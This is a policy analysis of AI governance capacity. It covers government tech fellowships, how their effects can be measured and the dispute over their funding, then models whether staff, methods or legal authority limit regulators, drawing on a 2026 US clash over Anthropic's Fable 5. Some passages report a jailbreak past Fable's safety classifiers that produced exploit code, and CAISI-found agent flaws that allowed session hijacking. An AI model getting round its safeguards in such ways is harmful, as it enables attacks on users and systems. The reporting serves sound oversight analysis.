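The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and the end of 2025 and was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Most fellows work on AI or biotechnology. Past hosts include the Commerce and State Departments, the Senate Commerce Committee and think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment. Horizon has taken historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers and data scientists, and it accepts "deep self-study" as evidence of expertise. Many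 fellows are therefore probably technically literate but unable to run a model evaluation.

Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time roles in "policy and government". This category includes jobs at think tanks, so the figure does not show how many alumni went into government. Horizon's near-perfect record of placing fellows with hosts has the same limitation, because a think tank may take a fellow whom no agency or congressional office wants.

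TechCongress began with two fellows, chosen from 213 applicants, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. It placed 15 fellows in January 2026. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows* lists a former Microsoft engineer who had built features for the company's AI platform and a software engineer who had worked on security for government agencies.

The programme has since become less focused on AI expertise. It first looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds, but now also counts journalists, geneticists and economists as technologists, Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. For 2027 it is concentrating on climate and energy, the modernisation of government, and science policy. Congress needs advice on these subjects too, but the number of TechCongress fellows will increasingly overstate how many people the programme supplies to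 work on AI.

TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the program's 130 fellows (27 per cent) had gone on to full-time jobs on congressional staff by December 2025, including five that year. TechCongress also reports that over two-thirds of fellows stay in the public sector, but elsewhere it describes two-thirds of its alumni as working in "the public sector and social impact spaces", which would include charities. The figure for congressional staff is lower but more useful, because it counts a specific kind of job.

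### Training, research and shorter placements

Many programmes called fellowships do not place anyone in government. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, for example, is a course for existing staff. Samuel Hammond of the foundation told Transformer that technical talent was scarce in general, "but especially on the right". A founder of the US Digital Service designed a similar course at Georgetown University for congressional staff of both parties (Georgetown McCourt School's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*). These courses can improve the advice a legislator gets without adding a post, and the staff they teach already know how a bill passes.

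Horizon's Career Accelerator is for people trying to get into AI policy. It lasts nine months and gives each participant a mentor, often a current or former Horizon fellow, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The first two cohorts had more than 60 participants, and Horizon committed about $400,000 in grants to help with their career changes. It plans to take at least 100 people a year. Counting participants as fellows would be misleading, because they still have to find a job.

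GovAI, a research organisation in London, pays fellows £12,000 for three months of work on AI governance. Fellows on its "applied track" do projects other than research, some proposed by UK AISI (GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*). Fellows in its Washington programme choose their own research projects (GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*). GovAI says its alumni have gone into the American, British and EU governments, as well as AI companies and universities, but gives no numbers. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has fellowships closer to the American placements, which bring people from industry into the public sector for a year.

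Stanford University's summer programme places students only briefly. Its first nine graduate fellows took a spring course on technology policy, then worked in federal offices, Congress and think tanks in 2023 (Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023)).

| Programme | What it offers | Latest intake | Length | Later jobs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Placement in government or a think tank | 35 (2026) | 6 or 12 months, sometimes renewed | Over 90% in policy and government |
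| TechCongress | Placement in Congress | 15 (2026) | 10 or 12 months | 27% on congressional staff; over two-thirds in the public sector |
| Stanford | Summer placement | 9 (2023) | A summer | No figure |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | Training, mentoring and grants | Over 60 in its first two cohorts | 9 months, part-time | No figure |
| GovAI, London | Projects and seminars | No figure | 3 months | No figure |

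### Fifty fellows a year

Horizon and TechCongress together placed or planned to place about 50 people in 2026, not counting the Rapid Response fellows. US Tech Force alone aimed to recruit 1,000 people. In 2024, federal agencies told the Biden administration's task force that they needed over 350 more AI staff than they planned to hire. At 50 people a year, the two programmes would take seven years to supply that many. In practice they would take longer, because some of the 50 specialise in biotechnology or climate and some work at think tanks.

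Fifty is a large number compared with the size of the offices that oversee frontier AI. CAISI asked for 34 extra posts, and the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. Even a dozen specialists are noticeable in Congress. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* (Irwin, 2026) found that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone directly to work only on AI. In other offices, an aide covers AI along with several other subjects.

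Fellowships could plausibly help a committee or a testing body, but they are far too small to staff the government. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needs its own permanent experts.

### What a 90 per cent retention rate can show

The Horizon fellowship selects people who want to work in government and are good enough to get a job there, so some would have found one without it. Measuring the fellowship's effect requires knowing how many of them would have.

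Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 90 of them then work in policy. The table shows two possibilities for what the same people would have done without the fellowship. In the table, each fellow costs $150,000, which is Horizon's standard salary for 2027 plus its $17,000 benefits stipend and $3,000 for professional development.

| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who work in policy afterwards | 90 | 90 |
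| Those who would have done so without the fellowship | 85 | 30 |
| Additional people in policy | 5 | 60 |
| Cost per additional person | $3 million | $250,000 |

The programme would report a 90 per cent retention rate in both cases, even though its effect was 12 times as large in the second. The cost figures are a little unfair to the programme because they leave out the value of each fellow's year of work. They also err in its favour by leaving out the fact that the government gains nothing when a former fellow gets a post that an equally good candidate would have filled.

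Neither Horizon nor TechCongress reports what happened to a comparison group. The best available substitute is a study by Linos and colleagues, which followed 2,141 fellows and unsuccessful finalists from four other American programmes. None of the four specialised in AI, and one was the Presidential Management Fellows, the federal government's own scheme for recent graduates. Linos and colleagues compared the change in each group's rate of government employment after people applied. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as one group always having been more interested in public service.

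In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job than finalists who were not selected. The gap shrank over time but lasted for at least eight years. Finalists were about as likely as fellows to have a job, but more of them worked in universities, professional services and companies. Still, 57 per cent of finalists worked in government at some point in the following years.

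The true effect may be smaller than 30 percentage points. The programmes didn't choose fellows at random, and some finalists missed out because no office took them. Those people might have had more trouble getting a government job anyway. The result may also not carry over to AI. Machine-learning engineers have better-paid alternatives than most of the people in the study, which would make fellows harder to keep but would also mean that fewer finalists went into government without a fellowship. If the 30-point effect did apply to Horizon and TechCongress, 50 fellows a year would put about 15 more people in government the following year than otherwise.

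Many technology fellows later leave government. The researcher Sarah Schacht traced 438 former fellows of three older programmes, Code for America, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and Fuse Corps. Only 76 of them, or 17 per cent, were still in government two jobs later, according to FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. About a fifth became suppliers to the government within two years. The percentages are rough because Schacht relied on LinkedIn and other public sources and could not trace some of the fellows. One explanation Schacht gives is that fellows who wanted to stay needed to start looking for a job six to eight months before the fellowship ended, but began too late.

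This is compatible with Horizon's 90 per cent. Schacht counted only government jobs and looked two jobs ahead, while Horizon also counts policy jobs outside government, and most of its alumni finished the fellowship recently. The two could be compared if Horizon published the share of each cohort in government after one, three and five years.

#### The Founders Pledge assessment

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, called Horizon "one of the best bets" for supporting new talent in the field. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, along with other people in American policy. All the fellows said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service.

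The interviews are evidence that the fellowship had an effect, because the fellows know their own plans best. But people tend to speak well of a programme that launched their career, and they can't easily know what they would have done without it. Founders Pledge did not interview unsuccessful finalists, who could have shown how difficult the alternative routes were. It acknowledged that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Its recommendation therefore relies heavily on Horizon's record of finding good placements and on the judgement that government badly needs such people.

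Founders Pledge also thought Horizon could easily grow with more money. In its January 2026 job advert, however, Horizon said it was limited by its staff's capacity. More money can pay for more staff, but they take time to hire and train.

Horizon, like the organisers of training courses, could measure its effect fairly cheaply with a lottery. If it had 70 suitable finalists for 35 places, it could choose the fellows at random and contact all 70 two years later. If 90 per cent of the fellows and 60 per cent of the others were working in policy, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the rates were 90 and 85 per cent, the groups would be too small to show whether the fellowship had made a difference, and Horizon would need to combine several years' results. A lottery would prevent Horizon from picking the very best candidates, so it might prefer to use one only for candidates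 it judged equally good. Even without a lottery, it could start by publishing what its rejected finalists go on to do.

### Contributions to laws

Fellows have worked on several laws, but the published accounts rarely make clear what they contributed. TechCongress' *What we have done* credits its fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from China's Xinjiang region. It also lists the OPEN Government Data Act and changes to defence procurement rules that help start-ups compete for contracts. One fellow in Nancy Pelosi's office counted $7 billion for internet access among the results of her work and recalled, "I got to be in the room when that happened".

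Members of Congress, committee lawyers and campaigners also worked on these laws, most of which would probably have passed without any particular fellow. A fellow may have improved a definition or caught a technical mistake, but the accounts contain no examples of either. None of these laws regulates frontier AI. The AI example on the TechCongress list is helping to organise the Senate hearing where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified.

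The clearest contribution to AI policy came from Avi Gupta, a Stanford master's student in computer science who spent the summer of 2023 at the White House budget office, working on guidance for agencies that use AI. When generative AI became a priority, Gupta's small team knew about the subject and helped draft Executive Order 14110, the president's main order on AI, which lasted less than 15 months. This account comes from Gupta, who described it as being in the right place at the right time. That a student on a summer placement helped write the order also suggests how few people in the building understood AI.

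On her first day with a Senate committee, another Stanford fellow, Liana Keesing, proposed a hearing on how the government buys AI. The committee agreed, and Keesing stayed on to help write a bill based on what the committee learned. Fellows may have the most influence when they set a committee's agenda, because an office without a specialist might never think to raise such a topic.

### The dispute over Horizon's funding

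In October 2023, Politico reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. According to Lazzaro's summary of the report, three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal had another, who had come directly from OpenAI.

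Critics thought the fellows were steering Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks instead of rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Lazzaro described the arrangement as an attempt by Silicon Valley to influence the government from the inside.

Zwetsloot replied in the Chronicle the following month. Open Philanthropy had started the fellowship and given almost $3 million for its 2022 class, but he said he had run it independently and that the plan had always been to set up a separate organisation with several funders. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts decide what they work on. It refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. When asked about fellows from AI companies, he pointed out that some former employees of these companies are highly critical of them.

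In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* renewed the criticism from a different angle, focusing on controls on advanced chip exports to China. Many supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often focuses on catastrophic risks from AI, favor these controls. Two fellows had worked on the controls in government and then received offers to stay. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a third fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Examiner asked whether that fellow had helped shape the bill, but Banks's office did not respond.

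The Examiner also quoted a critic of Horizon, Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, who said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon answered that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum and that it does not screen applicants for their views. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. An unnamed source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

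The two sets of accusations are hard to reconcile. In 2023 critics accused the fellows of protecting technology companies from regulation, but in 2025 critics accused them of supporting rules that would reduce the sales of Nvidia, one of the largest. Neither article describes a fellow changing a legislator's position. Members of Congress choose their fellows and can ignore them, and they hear from companies far more often. By Lazzaro's figures, five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022, while Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

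But Horizon's assurances don't fully resolve the concern. A funder can influence policy without giving instructions, by paying for more people who already share its priorities. If news of the fellowship spreads mainly among people who worry about catastrophic risks, they will be over-represented among fellows even if Horizon selects purely on merit. To check this, Horizon could survey applicants and fellows anonymously on a few disputed policies and publish the results.

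Its claim to have diverse donors is also hard to check. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first independent year. In 2024 the two largest grants, $7.5 million and $3.4 million, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which donors open an account and recommend where the money goes. The filings list the fund but not the donor, so the money could have come from one person or dozens.

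TechCongress has stricter funding rules. It accepts no corporate money and gets no more than a quarter of its budget from any single funder. This makes it much less dependent on any one donor, although its fellows can still come from technology companies and return to them.

### Short terms and free staff

When a fellow leaves after ten months, the office loses what they learned, and the next fellow has to learn it again. Suppose a newcomer needs three months to learn how Congress works. Five ten-month fellows in a row would give an office 35 productive months out of 50, while one employee who stayed throughout would give it 47 and would also remember why the last bill failed. Training before the placement shortens the learning period, and an office can keep the knowledge by hiring the fellow. By TechCongress's figures, just over a quarter of fellows have taken permanent jobs in Congress,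 so most have taken their knowledge elsewhere, though often to another part of government.

Kevin Kosar objected that Congress could hire technologists itself. A free adviser does give an office less reason to spend its limited budget on one. More than ten years after TechCongress started, House members' offices still appear to have no dedicated AI staff. That effect could explain this, but so, equally, could tight budgets and a belief that one aide can cover AI along with other subjects.

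TechCongress's founder argued the opposite to a House committee in 2021 (*Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*). The founder said that Congress was hiring TechCongress alumni and that two senators had created a fellowship with the Defense Department on the same model. On this view, offices learn what a technologist can do by hosting one for free, and some then decide to hire one. But the Defense Department fellowship also relies on temporary staff, so it is weaker evidence against Kosar's argument than a permanent post would be.

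The Trump administration has meanwhile dismantled the Presidential Management Fellows programme, one of the federal government's own main recruitment routes. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that fewer people with data science and cybersecurity skills would enter government as a result. If private programmes take over that work, their funders will matter more.

In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, began recruiting an AI specialist for his own staff, in addition to the aide who handles legislation. The post is called a fellowship, but his office is doing the hiring. Irwin reported that other members may follow. If most of the members who follow have hosted fellows, that would support TechCongress's argument. If former hosts instead keep asking for free fellows, that would support Kosar's.

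## Do people, technical research or legal authority limit AI governance most?

A fellowship that puts technologists in government helps only if they have methods for checking what developers tell them and someone is able and willing to act on what they find. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether technologists, methods or people able and willing to act are scarcest. The answer matters to a donor choosing between a fellowship, a research grant and a campaign for a new law.

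### Three positions

In 2024, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations called talent "the number one bottleneck" for the EU's AI Office. The office would have to judge whether general-purpose models posed systemic risks, and nobody yet knew how to do that reliably, so it needed people who could work it out. Petropoulos and Reddel wanted this expertise at every level, from scientific advisers to policy officers. Their argument is strong for the AI Office because the AI Act had already established that the office would receive enforcement powers, whether or not it had the staff to use them.

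*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) gives the best arguments that missing methods are the main limit, though it claims only that the obstacles are partly technical. It catalogues problems by what a government is trying to do, such as assess or verify, and by what it is trying to govern: data, computing power, models or their deployment.

More staff would not solve some of these problems. Suppose an auditor approves a model and the developer promises to offer the public that exact version. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a file of weights has not changed since the audit, but it cannot show whether customers' answers come from that file or from a cheaper or less cautious version running on the developer's servers.

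Checking whether a developer has declared all its training runs is just as hard. Reuel and colleagues mention the idea of building chips that report or limit the number of computations they perform. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check that others are following agreed rules on AI. Three use chips' security features or devices attached to the chips, and the other three rely on people, such as through whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

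The methods are still missing, though half of those proposed also need people. A regulator may also not need proof. Tax inspectors cannot watch every transaction, but they catch many cheats by comparing records. An AI regulator can similarly compare a declared training run with the developer's hardware records.

The third position is that a lack of legal authority and political will limits AI governance most. Transformer points out that nobody in the US government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. CAISI might therefore be unable to do its job even with a budget as large as UK AISI's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that interest in strengthening CAISI might surge after "some scary thing happens". If he is right, CAISI lacks authority because Congress, which could grant it now, lacks the political will.

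The AI Office is limited most by a lack of people, since it has legal powers but few evaluators. CAISI has respected evaluators and is limited most by its lack of legal powers. The verification problems affect both.

### A model with numbers

Suppose a regulator learns of 20 possible breaches a year. It has enough staff to investigate 12 of them, methods good enough to settle 8 and the legal power to act on 4. If every case requires all three, it can deal with at most four:

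result = min(staff, methods, authority) = min(12, 8, 4) = 4

Authority is the binding constraint, which means that increasing it would improve the result more than increasing any other input alone. Hiring more investigators would not improve the result. A law that raised authority from 4 to 10 would double the result to 8, and the lack of methods would then limit the regulator.

In practice the inputs can partly replace one another. A skilled tester with no power to demand documents can still learn a good deal from the public version of a model, and may persuade the company to fix what is wrong. A regulator with strong powers and few testers can make the company run the tests. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the three inputs and take the cube root:

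result = (12 × 8 × 4)^(1/3) ≈ 7.3

The result is higher than four because staff and methods now make up for some of the missing authority.

Suppose the same money could pay for investigators to handle four more cases, research to settle two more, or a campaign for a law that would raise authority from 4 to 8. The campaign has a one-in-ten chance of success, so the table shows a tenth of its benefit.

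| Remedy | Change in input | Gain if the scarcest input sets the limit | Gain if inputs partly substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire investigators | Staff from 12 to 16 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fund research | Methods from 8 to 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Campaign for a law | Authority from 4 to 8, with a 10% chance | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Legal authority is the scarcest input in both versions. If the scarcest input sets the limit, only the campaign for more authority is worth funding, even though it will probably fail. If the inputs can substitute for one another, the campaign is the worst of the three options, and it would need an almost 40 per cent chance of success to match hiring. Two people could therefore agree about what is scarce and still disagree about where to spend the money, because they differ over how far skill can make up for a lack of authority or how likely Congress is to act.

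Both versions also give a result of zero for a body with no authority. UK AISI gets results without legal powers over developers, so "authority" in the model has to include influence with ministers and companies.

### The US decisions on Mythos and Fable

The US government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 tests all three positions. In April, Anthropic had first shared its Mythos model with only a small group of organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Vetted partners who defend computer systems got Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests).

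Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI and others tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly among those briefed on its capabilities.

Then researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended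 Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

The next afternoon, by Anthropic's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed just after 5 p.m., requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

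#### The government's account

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026).

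In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness". Sources in the article also said the government had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of the 2 June executive order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said "our hands were tied".

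Officials already had little trust in Anthropic because they had learned that it had given Mythos to a foreign telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic said it cut off access when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The NSA has many technical experts of its own, so this was not simply politicians overruling people who understood the technology.

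#### Anthropic's account

Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything and disputed that the jailbreak was serious. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to at least eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all succeeded.

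Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders largely agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. But a trick that unlocks one harmless task might also unlock a dangerous one, and officials had little time to check if they wanted to act before attackers found it.

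CAISI exists to answer technical questions such as whether it would do so. Yet Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who gave input when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none came from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

CAISI may have had more influence on how the dispute ended. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". In a letter on 26 June, the government cited "significant progress" on the risks and let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique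 more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. That suggests the technical work had some influence. But Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had also pressed Commerce to reopen access, so the tests may only have made an agreement easier to justify.

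#### Which position fits?

More testers at CAISI would probably not have changed the 12 June decision, because CAISI had apparently already tested the model. This suggests that a shortage of people is not always the main limit.

Companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, which may have mattered because Bessent had no scale for judging what Jassy told him. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

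On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. Officials might have scored it higher, particularly since Fox Business reported that it had given access to the model's full cyber abilities. A scale would have shown which tests could settle that dispute, though it would not have settled it alone. Someone other than the companies whose models it rates would also need to write the scale, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

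Legal authority is the most complicated part of the case. The order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing power, and according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, its voluntary testing arrangement appeared to let developers release models over the government's objections. Ten days later, the government used export controls to exercise the power that the order had disclaimed. Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because the laws behind it were not designed for AI systems that the public uses online.

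So the government as a whole had enough power to force the models offline, at least until someone challenged it in court, but no rule tied that power to test results. If the law had required Lutnick to obtain CAISI's assessment and give reasons for departing from it, he might still have imposed the controls, but he would have had to explain what CAISI's testers had missed. Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process based on "technical facts". Christopher Padilla, a Commerce official under George W. Bush, made a related criticism of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

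The third position fits this case best, but in a narrower form than its supporters usually give it. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic, and each side had reason to blame the other. We also don't know what CAISI told ministers before 12 June. If it recommended controls, the lack of a visible link between its work and the decision would be much weaker evidence.

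### Why CAISI stopped publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on the day of Fable's release that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause, which was to last while the government carried out the 2 June order. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

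One reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, and the order had classified the government's new cyber tests. But a general pause also covers findings that would help defenders. In a letter from his office, Senator Budd pointed out that CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, information businesses could use to avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

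CAISI's pause in publishing research made it harder for people outside government to judge the Fable decision. The public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, whose safeguards CAISI had tested. Despite the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, the Associated Press was still reporting in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News).

Other information has become harder to get. In May the Commerce Department removed a website section about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and did not explain why. The White House later declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

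This reduces what the existing experts can achieve, though it doesn't show a shortage of experts or methods. A body without legal powers relies heavily on publicity, and a company has less reason to fear an unfavourable report if customers and legislators will never read it.

### Repairs without legal powers

Government experts can change what a company does even when the company is free to ignore them. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. UK AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological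 misuse, and some of those reports led to fixes.

OpenAI had its own reason to make these repairs, because they protected its customers' accounts from takeover, and they required little effort. A developer would be much less willing to delay a launch by six months because a government tester was worried. Companies can also stop cooperating, as Anthropic reportedly did in September 2026 when it withheld its latest model from UK AISI. Technical skill therefore seems to make up for missing authority mainly when the fix is easy and the company also wants it.

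Experts also have more influence when they can reach someone with power. Transformer reports that UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and that AISI's interim director, appointed in September 2025, was once chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Amazon's researchers had no official role, but their chief executive could speak to the Treasury secretary the same day, and that week they had more effect on US policy than CAISI appears to have had.

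### How experts change the other two limits

The model treats staff, methods and authority as separate, but experts produce methods. Petropoulos and Reddel wanted scientists at the AI Office partly for this reason. Suppose a law has raised the regulator's authority to ten cases, but its methods limit it to eight. If it moved some investigators to research, its staff capacity might fall from twelve cases to ten while its methods improved enough to handle ten. The regulator could then handle ten cases without hiring anyone.

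This works only if the staff can do research and their managers give them time for it. A lawyer who reviews safety frameworks cannot easily switch to designing tests. A busy regulator may also assign all its researchers to urgent cases and never develop the methods that would speed up later ones. Some problems may be too big for one agency. Chips that report their own computations would need the cooperation of chip companies, whatever the regulator's staff invented.

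Experts can also help create legal authority. Academics advised California's governor before the legislature passed SB 53, and a student fellow helped draft the 2023 executive order. But a president can revoke an executive order in a day, as the next president did with this one.

Legal authority can also help attract people. Transformer suggests that writing CAISI into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish, which might help it recruit. A researcher deciding whether to leave a company might care more about that stability than about another $20,000 in salary. If so, people who want more hiring should support the bill even though it would add few powers.

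### Could AI tools do some of the work?

AI tools could reduce the number of officials a government needs, but the reduction is limited by the work officials still do themselves. The thorough model test from the earlier examples takes ten people six weeks, or 60 person-weeks. Suppose 40 of these go on writing and running tests, and 20 on judging the results and discussing them with the developer. If AI did nine-tenths of the writing and running, the whole job would take 24 person-weeks, and the same team could test two and a half times as many models. Even if AI did all of the writing and running, the team could test only three times as many until it also trusted AI with some of the judging.

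The people still needed would be the experienced ones, who are hardest to hire. They would also have to check the AI's work, because a model used to evaluate a newer one from the same company might share the newer model's faults and fail to detect them.

Governments would depend on the companies they oversee for the best tools. Anthropic has offered the US government computing power for testing and research, and its own staff to work alongside official evaluators. This could greatly help a body as small as CAISI, but it could also make CAISI reluctant to offend a company whose help it needs. Political disputes can also cut off access to these tools. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models.

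AI tools do not supply legal authority either. In the model, using AI to double the regulator's staff capacity from 12 to 24 would leave the result at 4 if the scarcest input sets the limit, and raise it from 7.3 to 9.2 if the inputs can substitute for each other. So if AI makes expert work cheaper, the case for working on legal powers becomes stronger, unless skill can fully make up for a lack of them.

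### Another governance specialist or another technical researcher?

No one has reliably measured whether AI governance would gain more from another governance specialist or another technical researcher. The published opinions are informed but do not settle the question. Petropoulos and Reddel compared the AI Office's recruitment with that of two other institutes, but did not compare the results that extra recruits produced. Reuel and colleagues called for both more research and more expertise inside government, without estimating which would help more.

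Pay is a poor guide to what limits AI governance most. AI companies pay technical researchers far more than governments pay policy staff, but the researchers' salaries reflect what the companies expect to earn from their work. A researcher who makes a chatbot slightly better might be worth millions to a company but nothing to a regulator. Agencies' 2024 requests for more AI staff reflect what managers wanted and don't measure what the extra people would have achieved.

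In these cases, the main limit differs between bodies. In June 2026, a lawyer who could have persuaded Congress to tie export controls to test results would probably have done more for CAISI than another tester. The AI Office already has its powers, so another evaluator looks more valuable there than a lawyer. Neither judgement applies to a tenth hire of the same kind, because each one makes the next less useful.

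The AI Office could test part of the question by assigning an extra lawyer to 20 of its next 40 requests for information, chosen at random, and an extra technology specialist to the other 20. Reviewers who did not know which team had handled each request could then count the incomplete answers that the team had missed. This would show which recruit helped more with that task, but not the value of research on verifying training runs, which might produce nothing for five years and then make thousands of such requests unnecessary.
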